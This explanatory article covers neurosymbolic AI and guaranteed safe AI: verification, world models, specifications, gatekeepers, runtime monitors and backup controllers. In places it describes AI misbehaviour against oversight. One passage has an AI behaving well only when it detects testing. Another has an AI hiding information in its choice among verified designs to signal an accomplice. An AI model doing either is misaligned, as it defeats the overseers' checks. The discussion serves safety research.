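# Neurosymbolic AI and Guaranteed Safe AI: Can Explicit World Models and Logical Specifications Make Advanced AI Verifiably Safe?

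## Neural networks, symbols and formal guarantees: the background

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with reasoning over explicit symbols, such as logical rules or programs. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for making advanced AI safe, in which a verifier would use a mathematical model of the world and a formal specification of acceptable effects to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The two overlap, but a neurosymbolic system may have no guarantee, and a GS AI design may put its checks around an ordinary neural network.

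Both differ from the end-to-end neural system, which engineers train as one network from input to output with no hand-specified symbolic part. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that today's frontier models already rely on solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both as tools and as a source of training signal.

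### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from many very simple functions. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with one small enough to work out by hand. It computes 2x + 1 from an input x, then replaces any negative result with 0, so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives 0 because 2x + 1 is −3. A network that recognises objects in photographs is built the same way, but its inputs are pixels and its outputs are one number per category, scaled so that they add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

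The 2 and the 1 in this example are the network's parameters. In a real network, training sets them automatically. It starts from arbitrary values, measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples (the "loss"), calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves them all slightly. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many times. Calculating the direction requires a slope, so the simple functions must be differentiable, at least almost everywhere. For example, max(0, x) works despite its sharp corner at 0.

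Anyone can see what the parameters of the toy network do. Printing out the parameters of a network with billions of them is almost useless, because what the network has learned about pedestrians is spread across a great many numbers, none of which stands for "pedestrian". In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) describe such representations as excellent at capturing statistical structure but hard to inspect or intervene in. There is also no full definition of the task to check the network against. A programmer can define mathematically what it means to sort a list, but, as Albarghouthi notes, nobody can do the same for recognising a cat, which is why people train a network to do it. People can still write down particular properties that the network should have, for example that a slightly brighter photograph of a dog should still be classified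 as a dog.

### Symbols, rules and three logics

In a symbolic representation, every part has a fixed meaning, and fixed rules govern how the parts combine. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building alarm that must go off when there is a burglary or an earthquake. This requirement can take the form of an if-then rule, a line in a program, or a logical formula, alarm ⇔ (burglary ∨ earthquake), where ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when". Anyone who knows the notation can read the formula, object to it and change it. A machine can also derive conclusions from it mechanically, for example that if the formula holds and the alarm is silent, there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake.

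Learning such a rule from data is harder than reading it. Changing "or" to "and" produces a different rule, and there are no intermediate rules that would let a training procedure move gradually from one to the other. The learner has to search among separate candidates, whose number grows very quickly as the rules get longer. Some systems do this, but according to Chiatti and colleagues, people often have to write purely symbolic representations by hand. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that hand-written rules are brittle when information is incomplete, and that computing with them becomes intractable in complex or open-ended settings. A machine that has only a video feed also can't apply a rule about burglaries until something determines whether the pixels show a burglary.

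Logics differ in how much they can express. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot that must not move right when there is an obstacle to its right. *Propositional logic* treats whole statements as units that are either true or false and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒):

obstacle_right ⇒ ¬move_right

An *interpretation* assigns true or false to every unit. Two units allow four interpretations, and this formula is false in only one of them, where there is an obstacle on the right and the robot moves right. A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one interpretation makes it true, and *valid* if all of them do.

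The propositional version needs a separate formula for left, forward and backward. *First-order logic* adds objects, properties of objects, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), so that one line covers every direction d:

∀d (Obstacle(d) ⇒ ¬Move(d))

Neither formula mentions time, and a good many safety requirements are about the order in which things happen. *Temporal logic* evaluates a formula over a sequence of moments. With □ for "at every moment" and ○ for "at the next moment", a rule for a robot that works near people might be:

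□(person_near ⇒ ○stopped)

In words: whenever a person is near, the robot is at a standstill one moment later.

### Proving is not testing

A simple program for computing the absolute value of a whole number x returns −x if x is below 0 and x otherwise. To check that the result is never negative, a tester would run the program on 5, −5, 0 and perhaps a million random numbers, and see it pass each time. A proof instead covers every whole number by going through the two branches. If x is below 0, the program returns −x, which is above 0. If x is not below 0, the program returns x, which is not negative.

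This program is one of the first examples in the official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the property beside the code as a *postcondition*, a statement that must hold whenever the program returns, and can add a *precondition*, a statement that must hold before it starts. Dafny then searches for the proof automatically.

The same reasoning fails in Java. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal to extend the language's standard library, notes that taking the absolute value of the most negative integer returns that same negative integer. Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so, as Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative* explains, the lowest one has no positive counterpart. This is one bad input among roughly 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it, whereas an attempted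 proof fails immediately at the step "if x is below 0, then −x is above 0". Dafny's proof of the same property for the same program succeeds because it assumes that integers have no lowest value. A proof is always about a mathematical model of a system, and applies to the system itself only as far as the model fits.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that this is slightly exaggerated, because testing every possible input is a proof when the number of inputs is finite. An ordinary computer can test a program on all 4.3 billion 32-bit integers. But a program that takes two such integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and one that takes camera images has far too many to test.

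A proof also covers only the stated property. The Dafny guide shows that a program that ignores x and always returns 0 satisfies "the result is never negative" too. Ruling out that program requires a stronger postcondition, which states that the result is not negative and equals either x or −x.

The same method works on neural networks. Suppose we claim that the toy network max(0, 2x + 1) never outputs more than 3 when x lies between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi's recipe is to translate the network into a formula (v = 2x + 1; if v > 0 then y = v; if v ≤ 0 then y = 0), then add the precondition, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the *opposite* of the claim, y > 3. A solver, a program that searches for satisfying interpretations, then looks for values of x, v and y that meet all these conditions. If it finds any, the value of x is a *counterexample*, an input on which the claim fails. None exist here, because v cannot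 exceed 3, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier's usefulness depends on its soundness and completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as *sound* if every proof it produces is valid and every counterexample is genuine, and as *complete* if it produces one or the other in finite time for any network. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never produces an answer is sound. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms, which are familiar to Dafny's users. When Dafny rejects a program, either the code does not match the specification or the verifier failed to find the proof, and it can be difficult to tell which.

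The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to models. In Albarghouthi's usage, a formula that stands in for a network is sound if it includes all of the network's behaviours, and complete if it adds no others. A model that is sound but not complete is a *sound overapproximation*, which includes everything the real system does but may also allow more.

Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each node can take, illustrates this. Suppose a network sends its input x down two paths and subtracts one from the other, so the output is x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each path a range of 0 to 1. It doesn't track that both paths carry the same value, so it gives the output a range of −1 to 1. That range is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.5, although both are true. An overapproximation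 sometimes prevents the verifier from approving a harmless system, but this is safer than using a model that omits a behaviour, which may lead the verifier to approve a dangerous system.

### A definition of neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic AI has its own journal and conference, but it went a long time without an agreed definition. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives two reasons. The first is that the name covers very different combinations of neural and symbolic parts. The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six types, some tightly coupled and some loosely. The second is that researchers concentrated on building one-off systems that would score well on the latest benchmarks, rather than working out what the systems had in common.

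De Smet and De Raedt's own proposal is that a neurosymbolic model combines a logic with *beliefs*, which are weights that typically come from a neural network. To draw an inference, go through all the interpretations, keep those that the logic selects, weight each by how strongly the network believes in it, and add up. For a formula φ this gives

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

where the sum runs over the interpretations ω. The logic function l is, in the simplest case, 1 if ω makes φ true and 0 if it does not, and b is the belief in ω. (For symbols with continuous values the sum becomes an integral.)

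In the alarm example, suppose one network processes the video and outputs a burglary probability of 0.2, and another processes the seismic sensor's data and outputs an earthquake probability of 0.1. "Burglary" and "earthquake" are *neural predicates*, logical symbols whose truth values a neural network supplies. If the two events are independent, the weights are as follows.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Belief | "Burglary or earthquake" |
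|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | true |
| true | false | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | true |
| false | true | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | true |
| false | false | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | false |

The probabilities of the three rows in which the formula is true add up to 0.28, which is the probability that the alarm should sound. If the correct answer for this recording was "alarm", training can adjust the two networks to raise this probability, even though the recording has no label for which of the two events took place.

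Other logics fit the same scheme. *Fuzzy logic* replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and in one common version "or" adds the degrees and caps the sum at 1. If "burglary" and "earthquake" are each half true, then "burglary or earthquake" is completely true, whereas two independent probabilities of 0.5 would give 0.75. So what it means for a system to satisfy a rule depends on which logic the system uses.

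De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into their definition. They acknowledge that some tasks, such as finding the single most likely interpretation, need an extra step. The definition covers inference but not how a system should learn. Researchers also still disagree about what "neurosymbolic" means. A year later, Chiatti and colleagues apply the word far more widely, to the game-playing system AlphaGo, to language models that call external tools, and to networks with laws of physics in their training objective. In this broad sense, much of today's successful AI is already neurosymbolic, so a claim about what "neurosymbolic AI" can or cannot do may be true in the broad sense but false in the strict one.

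### Three places for the symbols

For safety, the more useful question is where in a system the symbols sit, since each place supports a different kind of guarantee.

Designers can build logical rules into the network's training or output. In the alarm example, three networks could separately predict burglary, earthquake and alarm, with a penalty in training whenever their predictions contradict the rule. Semantic loss is a penalty of this type. Derkinderen and colleagues stress that such a penalty creates only a soft bias towards the rule. Violations become rarer but remain possible. Alternatively, the system can compute the alarm from the other two predictions, or give zero probability to any combination of outputs that breaks the rule. Every output then obeys the rule by construction. This guarantees that the predictions are consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong about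 what is happening in the building.

Symbols can also sit *around the network, as a check*. The network proposes an action, and a separate component, often called a shield or gatekeeper, compares it with a formal specification and blocks or repairs it if necessary. The network itself can be opaque, because the guarantee covers only the actions that pass the check. Marra and colleagues note that this guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. For example, a gatekeeper that does not detect the person will let the robot carry on. Where those assumptions are uncertain, a bound on the probability of failure may have to replace a worst-case guarantee, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems in general. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)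 proposes turning properties verified before deployment into monitors that run alongside the machine, because the models and assumptions used at design time cannot anticipate everything it will encounter.

Finally, symbols can stand *in place of the network, as a learned program*, where learning produces a set of rules or a piece of code. AnyBURL, which Chiatti and colleagues discuss, learns explicit rules from a database of facts and uses them to infer new facts. In program synthesis, a neural network may write the code, but the code is what runs. People can read the result, at least in principle, and a verifier can treat it like the absolute-value program and try to prove a property of everything it will ever do, before anyone runs it. The proof covers only the symbolic part. If the program's first line checks whether a person is near, and a neural network answers from a camera image, the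 proof does not show that the answer is correct.

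## The case for guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification, verifier

GS AI takes its name and definition from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. Dalrymple and colleagues want a check on what an AI's action would *cause*, with a number for how likely it is to go wrong, whereas a simple shield may only compare the action with a list of forbidden ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since listed "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority, and ARIA, a British research funder, has paid for a similar programme.

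### Why the authors do not rely on testing

Developers mostly look for danger in an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. Evaluators run it on test cases, red teams attack it with inputs meant to produce harmful outputs, and developers patch the failures that turn up. Dalrymple and colleagues object that this process puts no limit on the failures it misses, because nobody can try every input or every environment in which people will later use the system.

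Passing a series of tests can put a statistical upper limit on a system's failure rate, but a low limit requires many tests. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for cases that resemble the tests. After release, the system will meet new situations and people who deliberately search for inputs that break it. A capable AI might also behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing it, in which case the three million passed tests are no evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time.

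*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the paper's co-authors, compares advanced AI with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. It argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. The comparison is imperfect, since regulators accept a great deal of testing for aircraft and medical devices too. But engineers understand the physics of an aircraft well enough to calculate how it should behave in conditions between those tested, and nobody can do this for a large neural network. The co-author expects developers to combine testing with GS AI.

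### The definition

Under the paper's Definition 3.1, a GS AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The developer may use a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. With a set of models 𝓜 and one specification φ, the simplest guarantee has the form

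P_M(the system violates φ) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜

where P_M is the probability according to model M, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. Developers who can't decide between two models of a chemical plant can thus keep both, and require the limit to hold in each.

The verifier needs a world model because most harm lies in the effects of a system's outputs, not in the outputs themselves. A program can enforce a rule about outputs, such as "Never send the command to open valve 3," by reading the commands. But "The pressure in the tank never exceeds 10 bar" is a rule about an effect, so the verifier needs a description of how the tank responds to the valve to find out which commands break it. This description can leave out most of the world. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system.

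A safety specification also differs from the reward function that developers use to train many AI systems. A reward function scores outcomes, and training adjusts the system to earn higher scores. A specification can instead forbid particular behaviour, such as communicating outside certain channels, copying itself to other computers or modifying its own source code. Developers can state the task separately, and then look for behaviour that reaches the goal while avoiding every forbidden state. This requires much less than a formal statement of human values, although critics doubt that logic can capture even this much of what people mean by safety.

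The definition doesn't restrict how the AI at the centre works, so the AI can be an end-to-end neural system. Such a system may have its own internal picture of the world, which nobody knows how to extract, but the verifier doesn't need it because it uses a separate world model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" presents this as a considerable advantage, since the strategy doesn't have to wait for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internals. A developer could also replace the AI with a better one and keep the world model and specification, which would spread their cost over several generations of systems.

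### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model | Explicit symbols? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and method | No |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | No |
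| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | Yes, in the models it generates |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Yes |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Yes |
| 5 | No particular model; the guarantee covers all possible worlds | Yes, in the specification |

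A probabilistic causal model lists variables, which of them influence which others, and with what probabilities. An engineer can read it and object to a particular line. On this scale, a neural network can be the entire world model at level 1, and at level 2 a network writes the causal models. At level 3, machine learning may still help write them, but people have checked every part of the result.

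Specifications range from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete formal statement of everything people might want in every context. At the levels in between, a learning algorithm may produce the specification, an AI system may write it as formal statements, or people may write it by hand. A learned specification can be a neural network that scores outcomes without using explicit symbols, but people need explicit symbols to audit a specification line by line. The proposal doesn't depend on reaching level 7. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a typical specification would state which conditions are unacceptable in one setting, such as a power grid.

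The verifier scale has the most levels, from 0 to 10, because a guarantee can fall short of certainty in several ways. Level 0 means no guarantee, and various kinds of testing belong in the lower part of the scale. Levels 6 and 7 require a proof that the verifier's estimate of the risk would *converge* on a correct value or limit with enough computation. The estimate may be wrong today, for instance because the computation has not yet found a whole group of bad outcomes, but it becomes more trustworthy with more computing power. Levels 8 and 9 provide a *sound bound*, which holds now, for example that a certain component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. A yes-or-no proof, such as one that two subsystems will never run at the same time, is stronger still.

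The verifier needs explicit mathematics to work with for convergence proofs and anything more ambitious, even if the system being verified is neural. A neural network can help search for a proof, and nobody has to trust that network if the proof comes with a certificate that a small trusted program can check.

Definition 3.1 excludes level 0 on each of these scales, since a system there lacks a world model, a specification or a guarantee. It also excludes a record of passed tests that yields no quantitative guarantee. Convergence proofs and probability bounds do qualify, so a GS AI system does not need a proof that nothing will ever go wrong. The wording is permissive enough that a black-box simulator, a learned specification and a convergence proof appear to satisfy it together, although the guarantee would then be about one neural network's predictions, as evaluated by another. The argument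 for high assurance is much more persuasive for the upper levels, where people can inspect the model and the specification.

### A guarantee for a machine with three states

Suppose an AI proposes an operating plan for a pump. Under this plan, the world model gives the pump three possible states: safe, warning and failed. At each step, a safe pump moves to warning with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and otherwise stays safe. A pump in the warning state fails with a probability between 0 and 0.1, and otherwise returns to safe. A failed pump stays failed.

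This model represents two kinds of uncertainty, because it treats the pump's behaviour as random and gives only a range for each probability. Engineers might know from their records that between 1% and 2% of safe pumps develop a warning at each step, but not where in this range their own pump lies, or whether its probability changes within the range from day to day. The model remains accurate as long as the true probabilities stay inside the ranges, which makes it a sound overapproximation.

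Now take as the specification that a pump which starts safe has at most a 0.5% chance of failing within three steps. In a temporal logic with probabilities, this is

P≤0.005 (◇≤3 failed)

where ◇≤3 means "at some moment within the next three steps".

The verifier has to find the highest probability of failure that the model allows. It can work backwards from the end. Write s_k for the worst-case probability of failure when the pump is safe and k steps remain, and w_k for the same when the pump is in the warning state. With no steps left, both are 0. A warning is never better than being safe, and failure is worse than either, so the worst case always takes the top of each range:

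s_(k+1) = 0.02 · w_k + 0.98 · s_k

w_(k+1) = 0.1 + 0.9 · s_k

| Steps left | Worst case from safe | Worst case from warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00396 | 0.1018 |

The probability that the pump fails within three steps is 0.00396, the sum of the probabilities of the only two routes to failure. The pump can go straight to warning and then fail, with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or it can stay safe for one step first, with probability 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00196.

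The plan therefore meets the limit of 0.005, and the AI may go ahead with it. If the specification had set the limit at 0.003, the verifier would have rejected the plan, and the AI could then have proposed a gentler one. If running the pump more slowly halved the chance of a warning, to between 0.005 and 0.01, the worst case would fall to 0.00199 and the plan would pass. The table of worst cases can serve as the certificate, because a short program can check every line with a few multiplications, without knowing how the table was produced.

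The refusal at 0.003 may have been unnecessary, as with any overapproximation. If the true probabilities are 0.015 for a warning and 0.05 for a failure after it, the pump's risk over three steps is about 0.0015. But if a pump in the warning state fails with probability 0.2, which is outside the range, the risk can be as high as 0.0079. The certificate for 0.005 would still be mathematically correct, even though the pump's actual risk could exceed that limit. One of the main points critics dispute is whether anyone can find ranges that hold for something more complicated than a pump.

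### Gatekeeper, monitor and backup controller

In the proposed deployment, the AI has no direct access to the world. All its plans and designs go through the gatekeeper, which releases them only after the verifier approves them. Some harmless outputs will fail verification, partly because the world models are conservative. Another reason is that no algorithm can block every program in a non-trivial class of dangerous behaviours without also blocking some programs outside it, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves.

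An AI that wants to cause harm might also hide information in an output that passes verification. If a part has 1,024 equally acceptable designs, for example, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits to an accomplice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the gatekeeper should demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. This is too strict for most engineering tasks, which have many good solutions, so the fallback is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

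The guarantee can also cover a fixed period, after which the verifier must approve the system again or it goes into a safe mode. In the pump example, a three-step period meets the limit of 0.005, but a four-step period does not, because its worst-case risk is about 0.0059. If the pump is in the warning state after three steps, its worst-case risk for the next three is 0.1018, so the verifier would not approve another period. Short periods make verification easier, but the risks add up. A hundred periods in a row, each with a limit of 0.005, allow up to a 39% chance of at least one failure. To limit the risk over ten years, a society has to write the specification for ten years or set a much lower limit for each short period.

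Once the system is running, a runtime monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If a pump spends 1,000 steps in the safe state, the model allows at most 20 warnings on average. After 50 warnings, the model is almost certainly wrong, and the monitor can switch to a more conservative way of running the pump. The monitor is less useful for checking the model's range for failures, because some pumps would have to fail before it could detect that pumps in the warning state fail twice as often as the model allows. Runtime monitors are therefore good at catching errors about common, harmless events but less useful for errors about rare, disastrous ones, which may matter most.

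Both the gatekeeper and the monitor need something safe to switch to. Engineers have long used a *simplex architecture* for this purpose. An advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, normally operates the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller when necessary. The module has to switch while the baseline controller can still recover, rather than wait until the next state is unsafe. A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it is too late to stop it.

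In the traditional version, engineers must prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe, which is hard for many machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. In their design neither controller has to be correct, because the decision module checks each plan as it arrives:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
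2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to check whether the whole sequence is safe, under every disturbance that the model includes.
4. If the sequence passes, the decision module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module uses the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

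For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 70 metres away needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The advanced controller proposes to hold the speed for one second. This would leave enough room, 50 metres, so the decision module accepts the sequence "hold for one second, then brake" and stores the braking part. A second later, the advanced controller proposes to hold the speed again. That would leave only 30 metres, so the decision module rejects the new sequence and carries out the stored one. The car stops 10 metres from the wall.

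The safety proof is short. It assumes that the decision module starts with a sequence that would keep the machine safe for ever. The module replaces this sequence only with another that would do the same, so it always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the two controllers do. A module that rejected every proposal would be equally safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller stays in control the whole time if it proposes only commands from which the machine can recover, the baseline controller always finds a safe sequence when there is one, and the decision module accepts all safe sequences.

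They tested the design in simulations where neural networks flew F-16 aircraft across a circle from different sides. When the networks controlled the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, fifteen aircraft crossed in a pattern like a roundabout, staying 1,500 feet apart. This is good evidence that an unverified neural controller can be both useful and safe within this design. However, the researchers acknowledge that safety depends on an accurate model. If the model in the earlier example didn't include wet roads, the car would hit the wall on one, because its brakes would slow it by only 3 metres per second every second and it would need about 67 metres to stop.

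A backup controller is attractive for GS AI because the verifier only has to show that the system will stay in a state the backup can recover it from for the next step or two, rather than that everything the advanced AI will ever do is safe. This suits machines that have a safe resting state. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and an aircraft can circle until a person intervenes. It's harder to see an equivalent for an AI that designs drugs or writes software, since a backup controller can't recall a design after someone has acted on it. Such outputs need a guarantee that covers all their later effects before they leave the gatekeeper.

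### Assumptions in the open

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits GS AI to systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, or could copy themselves and spread like malware, but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. An AI that could do so might act through effects that no world model includes. Within these limits, the approach suits well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. According to the paper, it is not promising for chatbots, because ordinary conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify formally what would be safe. The aim is to contain a powerful system while still getting useful work out of it, not to change its goals.

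A certificate would also help parties that don't trust each other. Two rival companies or governments could agree on a specification, and each could check the other's certificate itself. Evaluation and red-teaming results are harder for an outsider to check, because the outsider has to trust the people who ran the tests or obtain a lot of confidential information.

One objection is that a guarantee about a model is not a guarantee about the world. The co-author replies that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, any of which could be false. Developers who release a system because it passed its tests assume that the tests resemble the situations the system will face later, and those who train a system on written principles assume that training will turn the principles into the intended behaviour. GS AI also needs assumptions, but its designers have to write them down,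 and it's not obvious that they are more numerous or more doubtful than those behind other strategies.

This is an advantage in the pump example. The assumption that a pump in the warning state fails at most one time in ten is written down, so an engineer who has seen worse pumps can dispute it before anyone switches the machine on. An explicit assumption is no more likely to be true than a hidden one, but other people can find mistakes in it, provided they can read the model. When the world model is a black-box simulator, at level 1 of the scale, its assumptions are as hard to inspect as those of any other neural network, so the advantage applies only to the levels at which the model consists of explicit symbols.

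## Who proposes what, and how much of it must be symbolic

Researchers who want formal guarantees disagree about which parts of a system must consist of explicit symbols. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect the AI that people end up running to be conventional code with a proof attached. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) keep the neural network and specify the behaviour of the machine around it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would let neural networks do almost everything, including estimating risk. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed its answer since it began in 2024.

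| Agenda | Must be explicit | May be neural |
|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems | The program that runs, its specification, its proof, and the rules in the hardware | The AI that discovers the method and writes the program and proof |
| Verified AI | A specification of the whole machine, assumptions about its surroundings, and a formal abstraction of each learned part | The learned parts themselves |
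| Scientist AI | Theories about the world and questions about it, as statements in ordinary or formal language | The generator of theories and the estimator of probabilities |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | World model, specification, certificate and checker | The AI that runs, and the AIs that draft models and search for proofs |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | The product, such as a firewall, with its specification and proof | The AI that makes the product |

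### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that neural networks learn better than anything else. They attribute this to differentiability, which is an advantage only during training. A trained network is just one way of carrying out a fixed computation, and conventional software can use the same chips. So an AI could discover a method in the form of a neural network, and people could deploy it as code, which is much easier to verify.

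For example, a network trained on films of falling balls might predict their positions with thousands of parameters that nobody can interpret. A physicist's program needs one line, distance = 4.9t², with t in seconds and the distance in metres. A verifier can prove from this line that a ball never falls more than 20 metres in the first two seconds, since 4.9 × 2² is 19.6. It's unclear how many other skills can be written this simply. If the shortest program for recognising a cat is about as large and complicated as the network, translating the network into code gains very little.

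A language model could write the program itself, much as a physicist can write down a law of motion without knowing how her own brain works. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to do this for everything it knows would already be as capable as the systems they want to control. They propose instead that a different AI analyze the trained network using interpretability methods.

Either way, the result should be *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The software comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, so whoever runs it can check the proof instead of trusting the author. AI may find the algorithm, write the code and search for the proof. People control the specification, and AI helps them make it complete. No AI may write the program that checks proofs.

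Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce all this. A graphics processor would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order without one. Other rules, also in secure hardware, would govern who may change the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. Governments would require every provider of powerful hardware to comply, so that someone who downloaded a dangerous model would have nothing to run it on. This part of the plan depends on nearly all powerful chips enforcing the rules, including those already in use and those of uncooperative countries.

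According to the paper's subtitle, this is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of tasks people can). The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may find.

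The theorem guarantees that a proof exists if the property holds, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find. So a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it, and the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. The argument also covers only a formal description of the computer, so a proof about the program can hold while an attacker heats the chip until it miscalculates. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and propose sensors that detect tampering and chips that then erase their keys. But they list a provable model of every physically possible attack as a challenge for future research, so the guarantee they call the only path does not yet exist for hardware.

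### Guarantees for the whole machine

Seshia and colleagues would not translate the network at all. Since it may be impossible to specify formally what a network that recognises people should do, they specify the self-driving car around it instead, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This rule doesn't mention the network. (They call such a specification "end-to-end", but this has nothing to do with end-to-end neural systems.)

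Verification still requires some information about the network. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, must stay at least 5 metres from any obstacle, and has a perception network whose distance estimates are off by at most 2 metres. If the car brakes as soon as the estimated distance falls to 47 metres, the true distance is at least 45 metres, so it stops at least 5 metres away. The proof uses only the network's 2-metre error limit, so nobody has to interpret its parameters. But somebody has to justify that limit, and it doesn't help if the network fails to detect the obstacle. Because guarantees for learned components are usually probabilistic, Seshia and colleagues want to include the network's uncertainty in the model of the whole system. One way is to use ranges of probabilities, as in the pump example.

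The car's surroundings are harder to model. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and overapproximating what other drivers might do would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Seshia and colleagues therefore look for assumptions that are sufficient for the car to meet its specification and that the car can check as it drives. Weak assumptions are preferable because they hold in more situations, but designers may have to settle for stronger ones that the car can monitor efficiently and, if necessary, a human driver can understand. In the 2017 version of their paper, they reported that this approach worked in simple cases.

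The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has called for "well-founded AI", wants more structure inside the AI itself. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, favours a design with separate modules for tasks such as predicting events, estimating the current state of the world and choosing actions. Engineers could prove a property of each module, then combine the proofs according to how the modules connect. A module may learn, but its role must be explicit, which rules out an end-to-end neural system.

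Combining the proofs is a separate problem. Seshia and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that engineers had theories for doing this with digital circuits and embedded systems, but not with systems that mix learned and conventional parts. *Research Priorities* also suggests proving only that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling the real environment. This is a much weaker guarantee than GS AI aims for, since a robot that wrongly believes a room is empty could drive into somebody and still count as acting correctly.

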